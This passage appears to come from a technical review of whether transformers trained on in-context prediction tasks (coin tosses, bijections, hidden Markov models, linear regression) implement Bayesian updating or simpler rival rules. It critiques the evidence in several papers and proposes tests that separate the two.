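The exact Bayesian prediction averages the two ridge predictions instead of choosing between them. With one input, a weight prior of $N(0,1)$ and the single pair $(1,1)$ as context, the two noise levels have almost equal posterior probability. At the query $x=2$, the ridge predictions are 1.98 and 1.60, and the Bayesian average is 1.79. Short contexts like this one would show whether a predictor averages or chooses. In long contexts the noise level becomes obvious, and both methods give nearly the same answer.

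### A rival at distance zero

Agarwal and colleagues wanted tasks in which a network could succeed only by Bayesian inference. Their first task uses a random one-to-one mapping, or bijection, from 20 input symbols to 20 output symbols. Each sequence shows the mapping one pair at a time, and the network predicts each output from its input and the earlier pairs. There are $20!$ possible mappings, about $2.4\times10^{18}$. Training covered at most about ten million of them, so the network could not have memorised them all.

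After $j$ pairs, $(20-j)!$ mappings remain possible. For a new input, each unused output is correct under $(19-j)!$ of them, so its posterior predictive probability is $1/(20-j)$. With three pairs seen, for example, each of the 17 unused outputs has probability 1/17. Spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs therefore gives the exact Bayesian answer whenever the input is new. If inputs can repeat, the rule must also copy the output that appeared earlier with a repeated input.

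The transformer's entropy error on this task was 0.003 bits, but even an error of zero would not show that it tracks $20!$ hypotheses. A program can match the Bayesian predictions for new inputs exactly by storing one bit per output symbol, marking whether the symbol has appeared, and spreading probability evenly over the symbols that haven't. Agarwal and colleagues note that the set of observed outputs is a sufficient statistic, and use this to explain why an older recurrent network, the LSTM, does almost as well as the transformer. The same fact weakens their description of the result as hypothesis elimination. Their more careful claim, that the network computes the Bayesian input-output function, still holds because the even-spread rule computes that function too.

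Their controls are other kinds of network rather than explicit rival rules. Besides the LSTM, they trained Mamba and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Mamba is a recurrent design whose memory updates depend on the input. The MLP has neither attention nor memory and receives the whole context at once. In a third task, the networks must recall the symbol that was paired with a given cue.

| Network | Bijection, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov model, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
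|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

The MLP's error of 1.85 bits on the bijection task matches the entropy error of a constant forecast of 1/20 for every output, if the 19 inputs of a sequence are drawn at random with repeats allowed. The MLP apparently learned nothing from the context, as Agarwal and colleagues also conclude. The comparison rules out a predictor that ignores the evidence, but not one that uses it by a simpler method. Recall accuracy is even less informative about Bayesian updating, because the correct answer is certain and a lookup can find it.

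### Hidden Markov models and the two transformer errors

Agarwal and colleagues' second task is a better test. Each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. A header gives the network the transition and emission probabilities, and the network must track the hidden state as 20 observations arrive. The forward algorithm computes the exact posterior used as the reference.

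A plausible alternative is to run the same algorithm on only the last few observations. In the earlier example of the dealer who sometimes swaps coins, the correct probability of another head after a long run of tails and then two heads is 0.608. Using only the last two tosses gives 0.701. After five heads, the correct probability is 0.7208, and using only the last five tosses gives 0.7226, with an entropy error of only 0.0025 bits. Ignoring the distant past changes the prediction little because the dealer has probably swapped coins since.

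The paper reports two very different transformer errors, so whether the match rules out such a rule depends on the transformer. The error was 0.000075 bits in the main experiment and 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large, in the comparison of architectures. The paper attributes the difference to a smaller, parameter-matched model in the comparison, but the sizes it gives are nearly equal, at 2.7 million and 2.68 million parameters. If short-memory rules are about as far from the reference in this task as in the dealer example, the first transformer's error is small enough to rule out a five-step memory, but the second's is not. The ranking of architectures also depends on the transformer, since Mamba's error of 0.024 bits is lower than the second transformer's but far higher than the first's.

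The paper also leaves some doubt about what it measured. It defines the reference entropy once for the next observation and once for the hidden state. The additional check with KL divergence and total variation does little to resolve this doubt. The two values for the hidden Markov task conflict with Pinsker's inequality, as described earlier. For new inputs in the bijection task, the reported KL divergence of 0.00082 nats allows a total variation distance of at most 0.020, but the paper gives 0.027. Omitting the factor of one half from the definition of total variation could explain the bijection values. The paper also defines the KL divergence with the network's probabilities as weights, which would make it infinite whenever the network gives any probability to an output that has already been used.

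Agarwal and colleagues then tested the main transformer on longer sequences. Its average error rose from 0.000075 bits at 20 observations to 0.0125 at 30 and 0.0288 at 50. They interpret the smooth growth as evidence for an update that works at any position. But a network that cannot look ahead makes the same forecasts for the first 20 positions whatever the sequence length. If the average error there stays at 0.000075 bits, the error over the next ten positions must average about 0.037 bits, about 500 times as much. The network is still much better than the MLP, but its near-exact match ends soon after the training length.

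A close match at the training length can be misleading. In one variant, they trained a transformer without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 observations, the training length, but its average error rose to 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, the largest possible entropy for five outcomes is 2.32 bits. Training had found a different algorithm that made nearly the same predictions at the training length.

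In another of their checks, relabelling the hidden states left the error unchanged. This adds little evidence about which rule the network follows. The training distribution treats all five states alike, so a relabelled model is as likely to occur in training as the original, and a network with a low average error should pass the check whatever rule it uses.

### Do the model-selection tasks exclude simple rules?

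*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the bijection task harder by adding uncertainty about the kind of mapping. In one version with 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15, half of the sequences use an arbitrary bijection and half use a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16. Two pairs that fit the same rotation raise the probability that the mapping is a rotation from 0.5 to 0.938, because a random bijection would produce the second match only one time in 15.

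The even-spread rule is now wrong. Its entropy error, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all positions, is 1.28 bits. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an error of 0.12 bits, and one with 25 million had an error of 0.008 bits, so neither follows that rule. When Dalal and colleagues relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and put the key in a header, the smaller transformer's error was 1.28 bits. This matches the even-spread rule's error exactly and identifies it as the rule the network followed. A transformer with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits.

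The main experiment replaces rotations with involutions, mappings that pair up the symbols so that if A maps to B, then B maps to A. The inputs follow a fixed schedule: after every two new inputs, the third is an earlier output. This third input shows whether the mapping reverses itself. The 2.8-million-parameter transformer had an entropy error of about 0.01 bits, with or without relabelling.

A simple rule solves this task exactly. As long as no pair has contradicted an involution, the posterior probability of an involution depends only on how many new inputs and how many reversals the context contains, and the schedule fixes both numbers at every position. The probabilities after one to five pairs are 0.52, 0.55, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.996. A program can store these numbers and keep one flag that sets the probability to zero after a contradiction. At the first reversal query, it gives the expected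 partner a probability of $0.552+0.448/14=0.584$ and each of the 13 other unused outputs 0.032. At queries with new inputs, it needs a few more stored numbers to distinguish symbols that have not appeared at all from the other unused outputs.

Dalal and colleagues anticipate the objection that the network is only counting constraints. They reply that Bayesian model selection amounts to this counting, because the marginal likelihoods depend on how many mappings of each kind remain. This is correct for the predictions, but a network can learn the stored numbers directly as frequencies in the training data, without comparing two kinds of mapping. Dalal and colleagues list the predictable schedule as a limitation and suggest randomising it. That would rule out a table indexed by position, but not a somewhat larger table indexed by the number of new inputs and reversals.

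In a further experiment with 12 symbols, each mapping is either an involution or made entirely of cycles of length three. Neither kind contains the other, so the network cannot succeed just by preferring the smaller set until something contradicts it. However, the first reversal query shows which kind the mapping is. If A maps to B, the mapping is an involution only if B maps back to A. After two new inputs that leave both kinds possible, the posterior probability of an involution is 0.526, and one more observation moves it to 0 or 1. The reported error of 0.001 in this probability therefore comes mostly from positions where the answer is already certain. The entropy error is a stricter test, and at 0.077 bits it is seven times that of the first involution task. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out that the network simply recognises two-cycles.

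### Choosing contexts that separate the rivals

The even-spread rule illustrates the general remedy, which is to test the network where the rivals' predictions differ most from the reference. The experimenter should list the rivals and calculate these differences before looking at the network's output. Tal Golan and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2020 for comparing neural networks as models of human vision. They generated images that the networks classified differently, called controversial stimuli, and asked people to judge them.

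At a given context length, the half-count coin rule differs most from the Bayesian forecast when all tosses are the same. The KL divergence is largest after two heads or two tails, at 0.022 nats. After two heads, the Bayesian forecast for another head is 0.75 and the half-count rule's is 0.833. One third of all sequences begin with two heads, so the network has had plenty of training on this case.

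A search for the largest disagreement between the reference and the rival can lead to contexts so rare that the network's error there is weak evidence of the rule it uses elsewhere. One safeguard is to consider only contexts that occurred at least a few thousand times in training. Selecting contexts by how much the reference and the rival disagree doesn't bias the comparison, but selecting them after seeing where the network agrees with the reference would.

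The contexts needed to distinguish a rival algorithm from the Bayesian predictor depend on the rival. A coin predictor that gives extra weight to recent tosses agrees with Laplace's rule after an unbroken run if the weights add up to the number of tosses. Only mixed sequences, such as five heads followed by five tails, can distinguish the two. In the worked regression, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.8 and the Bayesian method both give a weight of 0.8 for the pair $(1,1)$. For the pair $(2,2)$, the Bayesian weight is 0.94 and the gradient-descent weight is 3.2.

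Once the contexts are fixed, one number can show where the network lies between the reference $m$ and a rival $g$. If $f$ is the network's prediction, compute

$$t=\frac{\sum(f-m)(g-m)}{\sum(g-m)^2}$$

over the test contexts. The value is 0 for a network that matches the reference and 1 for one that matches the rival, and contexts with larger disagreements automatically count for more. A coin network that forecasts 0.76 after two heads has $t=0.12$ on that context. The squared distance from the reference is still necessary, because a network can have $t=0$ and make large errors unrelated to this rival.

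For the even-spread rule in the original bijection task, $g-m$ is zero in every context with a new input, so $t$ is undefined. Separating the rule from Bayesian updating over mappings therefore requires contexts from a different source.

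## Which further tests can separate Bayesian updating from its rivals?

An experimenter can keep the trained network fixed, change the source of the test data, and calculate in advance how the Bayesian predictor would respond. That predictor still uses the training prior, so it often predicts the new data poorly. These errors help distinguish it from a rival that is simply accurate, which would not make them.

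Suppose every training sequence came from a single coin with a uniformly drawn bias, but in the test the probability of heads is 0.2 for 64 tosses and 0.8 for the next 20. A typical test sequence has 13 heads in the first part and 16 in the second. Just before the change, Laplace's rule gives a forecast of about 0.21, and a rival that applies the rule to only the last 20 tosses gives about 0.23. After all 84 tosses, Laplace's rule gives $30/86=0.35$ and the rival gives $17/22=0.77$, which is much closer to the true 0.8. A network that follows Bayes' rule under the training prior should therefore be less accurate after the change than one that follows the rival.

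Feder and Urbanke ran several tests of this kind. For each, they predicted the result from the training prior and the test's design, then measured it in transformers with frozen weights.

### The value of a prior

The simplest of these numbers is the difference in total loss between the two coin networks trained on different priors. It was 2.293 bits, compared with 2.290 for the exact predictors. A textbook rule that does not depend on the training prior would give a difference of zero. The test also excludes the half-count rule, which adds half a head and half a tail to the observed counts. If the network trained on the uniform prior had used this rule, the difference would have been about 2.61 bits, more than twenty standard errors from the measured value.

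This agreement mostly follows from the networks' close match on their own training distributions, since coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 occur under both priors. The other tests provide evidence beyond that match.

### Permuted labels

In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, as in the source with the hidden table, each label stands for a pair of independent coordinates. But here the 64 labels fill an 8 × 8 table that is the same in every sequence, so the network can learn it in training. For the test, Feder and Urbanke permuted the labels at random and kept the permutation fixed throughout the sequence. The Bayesian predictor still uses the old table, and its prior rules out the dependence between coordinates that the permutation creates.

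A smaller version has four labels, A = (0,0), B = (0,1), C = (1,0) and D = (1,1). After a permutation, the source might alternate between the groups {A, D} and {B, C}, choosing either member with probability 1/2. Under the old table, each coordinate looks like a fair coin. The Bayesian predictor eventually gives each label probability 1/4, although only two are possible at any step, so it loses one bit per symbol forever.

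In general, let $s$ be the current pair under the old table, with coordinates $s_1$ and $s_2$, and let $s'$ be the next pair. In long sequences, the extra loss over a predictor that has the true parameters tends to

$$H(s_1'\mid s_1)+H(s_2'\mid s_2)-H(s'\mid s),$$

where $H$ is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the next value. In the small example this is $1+1-1=1$ bit.

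The depth of a source is the number of random vectors the sampler multiplies to draw each row of a transition matrix. Greater depth concentrates the probability on fewer transitions. At depth four, the limit is 2.237 bits. The table gives the extra loss at this depth after 1,024 symbols, averaged over 1,024 sequences. It also includes a second test in which the transition matrices change.

| Test source | Bayesian predictor (bits) | Two-layer transformer (bits) |
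|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Labels permuted | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| One new matrix after 256 symbols | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new matrices after 256 symbols | 0.417 | 0.416 |

The limit applies to infinitely long sequences, so it is fairer to compare the transformer's 2.309 bits with the Bayesian predictor's 2.299 bits on the same sequences. The difference of 0.010 bits is small but real, with a standard error of 0.0016.

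A predictor that counted transitions between all 64 labels would eventually lose nothing, because the permuted source is still a Markov chain. The transformer's persistent loss excludes this rival. It also excludes a network that falls back on a uniform forecast when the data look strange, which would lose about 2.89 bits. At depth one, the losses are too close to exclude that fallback, at 1.045 bits for a uniform forecast, 1.039 for the Bayesian predictor and 1.040 for the transformer. Comparing the full distributions does exclude it, because the transformer's KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast was below 0.005 bits, while that of a uniform forecast would approach 0.08.

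Many rivals to Bayesian updating remain, because any rule that counts the two coordinates separately and converges to the observed frequencies has the same limit, whether it adds one, a half or nothing to each count. The 2.237-bit figure therefore tests whether the network keeps the factorisation, but does not test the prior over matrices. That prior matters in short contexts, where the match was weaker. After 32 symbols, the KL divergence was 0.072 bits for the two-layer transformer and 0.014 bits for each of two four-layer ones.

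### A source that changes midway

In the second test, the labels keep their meaning, but one or both coordinates switch to a new transition matrix after 256 symbols. Neither predictor receives a signal that this has happened. The true distribution of the next symbol and the Bayesian forecast are both products over the coordinates, so the KL divergence between them is a sum of two terms. Let $a$ be the expected extra loss from an unchanged coordinate and $b$ that from a changed one. The total is $2a$ with no change, $a+b$ with one new matrix and $2b$ with two. Changing one matrix therefore increases the total by $b-a$, and changing both increases it by exactly twice as much, $2(b-a)$.

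At depth four, the transformer's loss rose by 0.173 bits with one new matrix and by 0.350 with two. Feder and Urbanke list 0.345 as the prediction for two matrices, but that figure is twice the transformer's own increase for one matrix, so only the factor of two comes from the prior. The difference between 0.350 and 0.345 is well within its standard error of 0.011.

The doubling rules out a predictor that discards all its counts whenever anything changes, because its loss would increase as much after one new matrix as after two. Feder and Urbanke concede that any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and symmetrically shows the doubling. The absolute losses in the table are more informative. A predictor that used only the latest 256 symbols would have recovered completely by the end of the sequence, with the same loss whether or not the matrices had changed. The transformer recovered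 as slowly as the Bayesian predictor, which continues to use the outdated symbols as evidence.

### First appearances and the order of symbols

Two more tests use sequences from the training family but focus on predictions where simple rules fail. In the source with a hidden frequency ranking, all 64 rows of the transition matrix are reshaped versions of one ranked distribution. When a symbol appears for the first time, its row has no counts, so a predictor that treats rows separately has to forecast uniformly. The Bayesian predictor infers the ranking from the other rows. After 64 symbols at depth one, its forecast saved 0.799 bits over a uniform forecast, and an eight-layer transformer's saved 0.793.

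One rival predicts each symbol according to how often it has appeared so far. This works at low depths but not at depth eight, where each row concentrates on a few symbols. A symbol that has followed the same predecessor ten times may be common in that predecessor's row but not overall. At depth eight, the frequency rule's loss was 0.211 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's (standard error 0.049), while the transformer's was 0.012 bits higher (standard error 0.011).

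Feder and Urbanke also trained a transformer on a control source whose rows share no ranking, so the Bayesian forecast at a first appearance is uniform. The transformer's gain over a uniform forecast there was below 0.0005 bits, which rules out a built-in tendency to favour frequent symbols. The comparison with raw frequencies does not rule out a closer rival that counts how many different symbols have preceded each one, as Kneser–Ney smoothing does in language modelling.

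The other test measures how much symbol order improves prediction. When a symbol recurs, a predictor that knows the order of earlier symbols, and not just their frequencies, can raise the probability of whatever followed it before. Feder and Urbanke trained one four-layer transformer on ordinary sequences and another on sequences in which they had shuffled all the symbols after the first. They tested both on ordinary sequences and took the difference in loss as the value of order. They calculated the Bayesian value of order by comparing the exact predictor with one that treats the symbols after the first as independent draws. Shuffling the context of a single trained network is a different test, which tests coherence.

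At depth three, after 64 symbols, order information improved the transformer's predictions by 0.263 bits and the Bayesian predictor's by 0.262. Each figure has a standard error of about 10% of its value, so the size of the gain is less certain than a reader might infer from the close match. At depth zero every row is the same, so order carries no information. The Bayesian predictor isn't given the depth, and it predicts slightly worse there because it allows for the possibility that order matters. The transformer trained on ordered sequences also did worse than the one trained on shuffled sequences at every context length measured. A rule that used only symbol frequencies would show neither the gain at depth three nor the loss at depth zero.

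### Bayesian transfer

Researchers who study human perception met the same problem earlier. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-optimal performance is a necessary but weak test. They describe a process that combines perceptual cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) note that the success of optimal-observer models does not imply that people carry out full Bayesian computation.

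Maloney and Mamassian propose *transfer criteria* as stronger tests, which require an observer to handle a new task in a familiar environment, or a familiar task in a new environment, without further learning. A Bayesian decision combines a prior, the evidence and the penalties for errors, so someone who has learned these separately can combine them in ways they have never practised.

Suppose a person sees three heads and a tail and must call the next toss. If both kinds of wrong call carry the same penalty, heads is the better call when its probability exceeds one half. If the penalty for wrongly calling heads is 2.5 times the penalty for wrongly calling tails, the threshold rises to $2.5/3.5=0.714$.

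| Prior | Probability of heads | Call with equal costs | Call with unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.667 | heads | tails |
| Bias 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.765 | heads | heads |

The person practises every combination except the two-point prior with unequal costs, and is then tested on that one. Someone following Bayesian decision theory would call heads, while someone who had learned the habit "call tails after this sequence when the costs are unequal" would call tails.

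Changing the costs does not test a network that outputs probabilities, because the experimenter applies the costs to the forecast afterwards. Changing the prior does test the network, but only if the context signals the change. With fixed weights, the same context always produces the same forecast, so a network trained on the uniform prior will forecast about 0.667 here whatever prior the experimenter has in mind. This is why Feder and Urbanke needed two networks to compare the coin priors.

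A single network could be tested this way if every training sequence began with a header specifying its prior. For a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, the correct forecast after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(k+a)/(n+a+b)$. The experimenter could leave the header (2, 6) out of training and check whether the forecast after three heads in four tosses is $5/12 \approx 0.417$. A network that had memorised a separate rule for each header would have none for this one. Tosses from many earlier coins in the context could also signal the prior, provided the prior varied in the same way during training. Feder and Urbanke's permutation and change tests contain no such signal, so the Bayesian response in those tests is to keep the old prior.

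### Contexts that training never covers

The main objection to such tests is that training hardly constrains a network's forecasts in very rare contexts. In the four-label example, a training source with two fair coordinates would alternate between the two groups for 20 steps in about one in a million sequences. The probability is far smaller for the 64-label source and 1,024 symbols.

A predictor that fails on such sequences may therefore still agree with the exact posterior on sequences drawn from the prior. Success is still evidence of Bayesian updating, because many functions fit the training sequences and only some of them make the predicted mistakes. The strength of this evidence depends on the rival. Success on the permuted labels is strong evidence against a table of label transitions, but almost no evidence against a rule that adds half a count to each coordinate.

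Some contexts can't be used to compare a network's forecast with the Bayesian one, because Bayes' rule gives no forecast for them. In the bijection task, for example, a context that pairs one input with two different outputs has probability zero under every mapping.

Failure on unfamiliar inputs matters more for claims about which algorithm a network implements. Least squares gives a definite answer for any set of examples, so the claim that a network implements it also applies to unfamiliar inputs.

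### Testing the least-squares claim

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether a transformer implements least squares, using noise-free linear functions of 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per context. They trained the transformer on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from the orthogonal subspace and from the full space. Least squares works equally well in either subspace. The transformer did well in the training subspace, but its error rose sharply in the orthogonal one. As they moved the query from one subspace to the other, the error grew gradually.

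The network's final internal vectors also changed when it failed. For each prompt, Hill and colleagues found the main directions of variation in these vectors. The first two directions were almost the same for all prompts from the training subspace, and the researchers used this pattern to define a region that should contain 95% of such prompts. On average, the region contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the orthogonal subspace. For a transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91% and 93%.

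These results exclude ordinary least squares as a description of the network on all inputs, but they bear less directly on Bayesian prediction. If inputs have two coordinates, for example, restricted training might use only points of the form $(x,0)$. The outcomes then depend only on the first weight, so the data cannot distinguish a prior in which the second weight varies from one in which it is always zero. After the example $(0,1)$ with outcome 2, a Bayesian predictor with the first prior predicts 2 for the same input. The example is impossible under the second prior, and a predictor that ignores the second coordinate would predict 0. Because the second coordinate is always zero in training, only weight decay changes the network's connections from it. Hill and colleagues also compared the transformer with least squares on inputs projected onto the training subspace, and its errors did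 not match that rule either.

In a second experiment, Hill and colleagues restricted the weight vectors instead of the inputs. They report very similar results and draw the same conclusion, but here the training prior does exclude the test tasks, and an exact Bayesian predictor would also fail. If the true weights lie in the orthogonal subspace, the outcomes are unrelated to every input direction that can matter under the prior. After five examples, the Bayesian predictor's expected squared error would be 2.25 times that of always predicting zero. From the eleventh example on, no weight vector allowed by the prior fits the data. The transformer's failure is therefore evidence against least squares but not against Bayesian prediction. Testing Bayesian prediction would require comparing the transformer's errors with those of a predictor that has the restricted prior, whereas the Bayesian baseline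 that Hill and colleagues describe has a Gaussian prior over all 20 dimensions.

They also stress that with more than 20 examples, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's, even on the training distribution. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the exact answer has zero error on noise-free data, so any approximate implementation, however good, would have an error many times larger.

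Garg and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion, that the transformer's error "degrades gracefully" on unfamiliar prompts. One of their tests reversed the direction of the shift, training on all 20 dimensions and testing on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace. The normalised error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20. The two findings are compatible because every input direction in that test had occurred in training.

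*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) gives further evidence that variety in training matters. It finds that a simplified transformer trained on linear regression fails when the input distribution changes. One gradient step with a fixed step size also fails, whereas the exact Bayesian prediction for a linear function does not depend on how the inputs were drawn. Larger, nonlinear transformers did better, especially when the input distribution varied across training prompts.

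*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports a failure that is harder to reconcile with Bayesian prediction. A 12-layer transformer learned to solve systems of 20 equations in 5 unknowns, but it was less robust than gradient descent when the outcomes came from a different distribution. Without noise, that many equations normally determine the unknowns completely, so an exact Bayesian predictor with any prior that gives every solution some probability would have solved the new systems too.

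One of Hill and colleagues' further experiments favours the Bayesian account over least squares. They trained a transformer on noisy outcomes and tested it on noise-free ones. Its error was close to ridge regression's and higher than that of least squares or a transformer trained without noise. A Bayesian predictor whose prior includes noise would make the same mistake, because it would keep shrinking its weights to allow for noise that is no longer there.

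## Does the network hold a posterior or only make the right predictions?

Under the uniform prior, the posterior after 3 heads in 4 tosses is Beta(4, 2), and the forecast for heads is 2/3. A posterior that gives probability 7/9 to a bias of 0.8 and 2/9 to a bias of 0.2 leads to the same forecast. A correct forecast therefore doesn't show which posterior the network holds, or whether it holds one at all. Experimenters have looked for better evidence in the network's longer-range predictions and internal states.

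### Different posteriors with the same prediction

Aswadi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression on two inputs, where the context is the single example $x=(1,1)$, $y=1$. They compare a Gaussian prior on the weights with a *spike-and-slab* prior, under which each weight is either close to zero or drawn from a broad distribution. With the Gaussian prior, the posterior is one elongated cloud centred on (0.5, 0.5). With the spike-and-slab prior, the posterior has separate concentrations near (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its mean is also (0.5, 0.5).

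The two posterior mean predictions therefore agree at every query. At $x=(1,-1)$ both are 0, although the full predictive distributions differ. Without noise, the Gaussian prior gives a normal distribution with variance 2, while the spike-and-slab prior gives peaks at $-1$ and 1. Squared error between point predictions cannot detect this difference, but KL divergence between the full distributions can.

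Even the full distribution of a coin's next toss depends only on the posterior mean of the bias, so it does not identify the posterior. Predictions further ahead contain more information, because the probability that the next $j$ tosses are all heads is the posterior mean of $\theta^j$. For two heads, this is 0.476 under Beta(4, 2) and 0.507 under the two-point posterior above. If the next toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the following toss is 0.714 under Beta(4, 2) and 0.760 under the two-point posterior.

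The forecasts after all possible continuations determine all of these averages, which uniquely determine the posterior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) likewise point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that one can identify the distribution over biases from sampled whole continuations, but not from single next tosses.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

Aswadi and colleagues use this fact to estimate a network's posterior without looking inside it. They apply *predictive Monte Carlo*, a method that Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced in 2020. It has three steps:

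1. Give the network a context and sample the next observation from its forecast. Add that observation to the context and repeat until the sequence is long.
2. Estimate the latent task from the completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times from the same context, and treat the estimates as draws from the network's posterior.

Starting from an empty context instead gives draws from the network's prior. The method works for an exact Bayesian predictor because sampling a sequence from its forecasts is equivalent to drawing a bias from the posterior and then repeatedly tossing a coin with that bias. In a long sequence, the share of heads is close to the bias.

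For the coin network, Aswadi and colleagues used contexts of 32 tosses and generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the estimates closely followed the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28), and those from an empty context followed the uniform prior. Stopping at 450 tosses makes little difference here, because an exact predictor's estimates from continuations of this length would have a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with 0.064 for the exact posterior.

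They then applied the method to three families of tasks, using two-layer transformers.

| Task family | Latent task | Context | Continuation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Probabilities of 12 outcomes | 16 draws | 239 draws | Share of each outcome |
| Linear regression | 8 weights | 8 pairs | 56 pairs | Least squares |
| Markov chains | 10 × 10 transition matrix | 8 symbols | 400 symbols | Transition counts, plus one each |

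In regression, the experimenter supplies a random input at every step and the network supplies only the outcome. Each network was trained on a finite list of tasks, so the references were again the list posterior and the posterior under the broad distribution.

A posterior over a list has all its probability on a few points, which a continuous estimate almost never hits exactly, so KL divergence would be infinite. Aswadi and colleagues instead use the squared *energy distance*, which needs only samples. If $U$ and $U'$ are independent draws from the network's posterior and $V$ and $V'$ are independent draws from the reference, it is

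$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|U-V\|-\mathbb{E}\|U-U'\|-\mathbb{E}\|V-V'\|.$$

The squared energy distance between two distributions is zero only when they are the same. Suppose one posterior puts all its probability on a coin being fair, and the other puts probability one half on each of the biases 0 and 1. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, but the squared energy distance between them is $2(0.5)-0-0.5=0.5$.

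With short lists of 4 or 8 tasks, the networks' priors matched the list in all three families, and their posteriors matched the list posterior on contexts from listed tasks. The match was loosest for Markov chains. As the lists grew, the networks' posteriors moved towards the posterior under the broad distribution, as the predictions had in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. With lists of intermediate length, the networks' posteriors first approached the broad posterior during training and later moved towards the list posterior.

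Some of the remaining distance comes from how the estimates are made. In the Markov chain task, a state is visited about 40 times on average in 400 steps. The estimator adds one to each count, so a true transition probability of 0.3 gives an average estimate of $(12+1)/(40+10)=0.26$, even for a perfect network. Aswadi and colleagues compare the estimates with draws from the exact posterior, which do not have this bias. Running the exact predictor through the same continuations and the same estimator would separate the network's error from the method's.

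### What the posterior adds to the predictions

For balls and urns, the change from the list to the broad distribution appeared in the posterior but not in the predictions. This does not establish that the posterior contains information that the predictions lack, because the comparison of predictions covered only the first 16 positions, where, as Aswadi and colleagues explain, the network is closer to the list predictor. The posterior estimates depend on forecasts at positions 17 to 255, and comparing predictions there might have revealed the change too.

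Predictive Monte Carlo uses only the network's forecasts, so it cannot show how the network computes them. Aswadi and colleagues interpret agreement on both the prior and the posterior as a sign that the network encodes the training prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. But a lookup table of Laplace's forecasts would pass the same test, so the recovered posterior need not exist inside the network.

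If the KL divergence between the network and the exact Bayesian predictor over whole sequences is small enough, their posteriors must also agree closely. Each estimate is a function of the completed sequence, and applying the same function to two random sequences cannot increase the KL divergence between them. For example, if the divergence for a whole sequence is 0.002 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the distribution of the network's estimates from an empty context differs from the exact predictor's by at most 0.032 in total variation. The method is more useful when the divergence is larger, because it shows which latent tasks the network assigns too much or too little probability.

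### When the draws have no clear meaning

When the regression network trained on 8 tasks received context from a task that was not on the list, its posterior matched neither the list posterior nor the broad one. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations and say they do not know which is correct. The network may really have a different posterior on such contexts, or the conditions that justify the method may not hold.

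The standard justification for attributing a posterior to the network requires the sequences it generates to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. By de Finetti's theorem, the network's forecasts are then the Bayesian ones under some prior over latent tasks. For Markov chains, the requirement is instead that a sequence's probability depends only on its first symbol and its transition counts, and that the chain keeps returning to every state. An exact Bayesian predictor for these tasks meets these conditions, but a trained network only approximates that predictor, and its errors can build up as it adds its own outputs to the context.

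Weaker conditions suffice for independent draws, but Aswadi and colleagues verified none of them for their networks. They argue that agreement with a known posterior is enough to validate the estimates in that case. This is reasonable, but it leaves the method unverified in the cases where an experimenter would learn something new from it.

They also review attempts to check the conditions on TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tabular data. One study found that TabPFN violates the martingale property, defined below. Another found that it departs from a weaker version of the property, although its uncertainty intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. A third needed so many simulations that its result was inconclusive.

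### Coherence tests

The conditions can also be used to test the network. Such tests are called coherence tests because they compare the network's forecasts with one another rather than with a reference. The simplest one shuffles the context. An exact Bayesian forecast for coin tosses does not depend on the order of the tosses, so any change in the network's forecast after shuffling is an error.

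The *martingale property* is a weaker requirement. The forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one, averaged over the possible observations in between. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, Laplace's rule forecasts heads with probability 2/3. After one more toss, the forecast will be 5/7 with probability 2/3 and 4/7 with probability 1/3, which again averages to 2/3. If the average changed, tosses simulated from the predictor's own forecasts would shift its forecast on average.

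The table shows how four coin rules do on both tests. The running average starts with a forecast of 0.5 and, after each flip, moves it one fifth of the way towards the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

| Rule | Martingale property | Exchangeable | Correct for the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Half a head and half a tail added | yes | yes | no |
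| Running average | yes | no | no |
| Laplace's rule on the latest toss only | no | no | no |

The half-count rule passes both tests because it is the exact Bayesian predictor for a different prior, Beta(½, ½). Coherence can therefore show that a network's forecasts are consistent with some prior, but not that this prior is the training prior.

The running average passes the martingale test even though it is not Bayesian for exchangeable tosses. It gives tails, heads, heads a probability of 0.104 but heads, heads, tails only 0.096, whereas exchangeability requires the two to be equal. If it generates a long sequence, the tosses eventually become almost all heads or almost all tails. Predictive Monte Carlo would then yield a prior with half its probability at each extreme, although the running average does not follow Bayes' rule under any prior.

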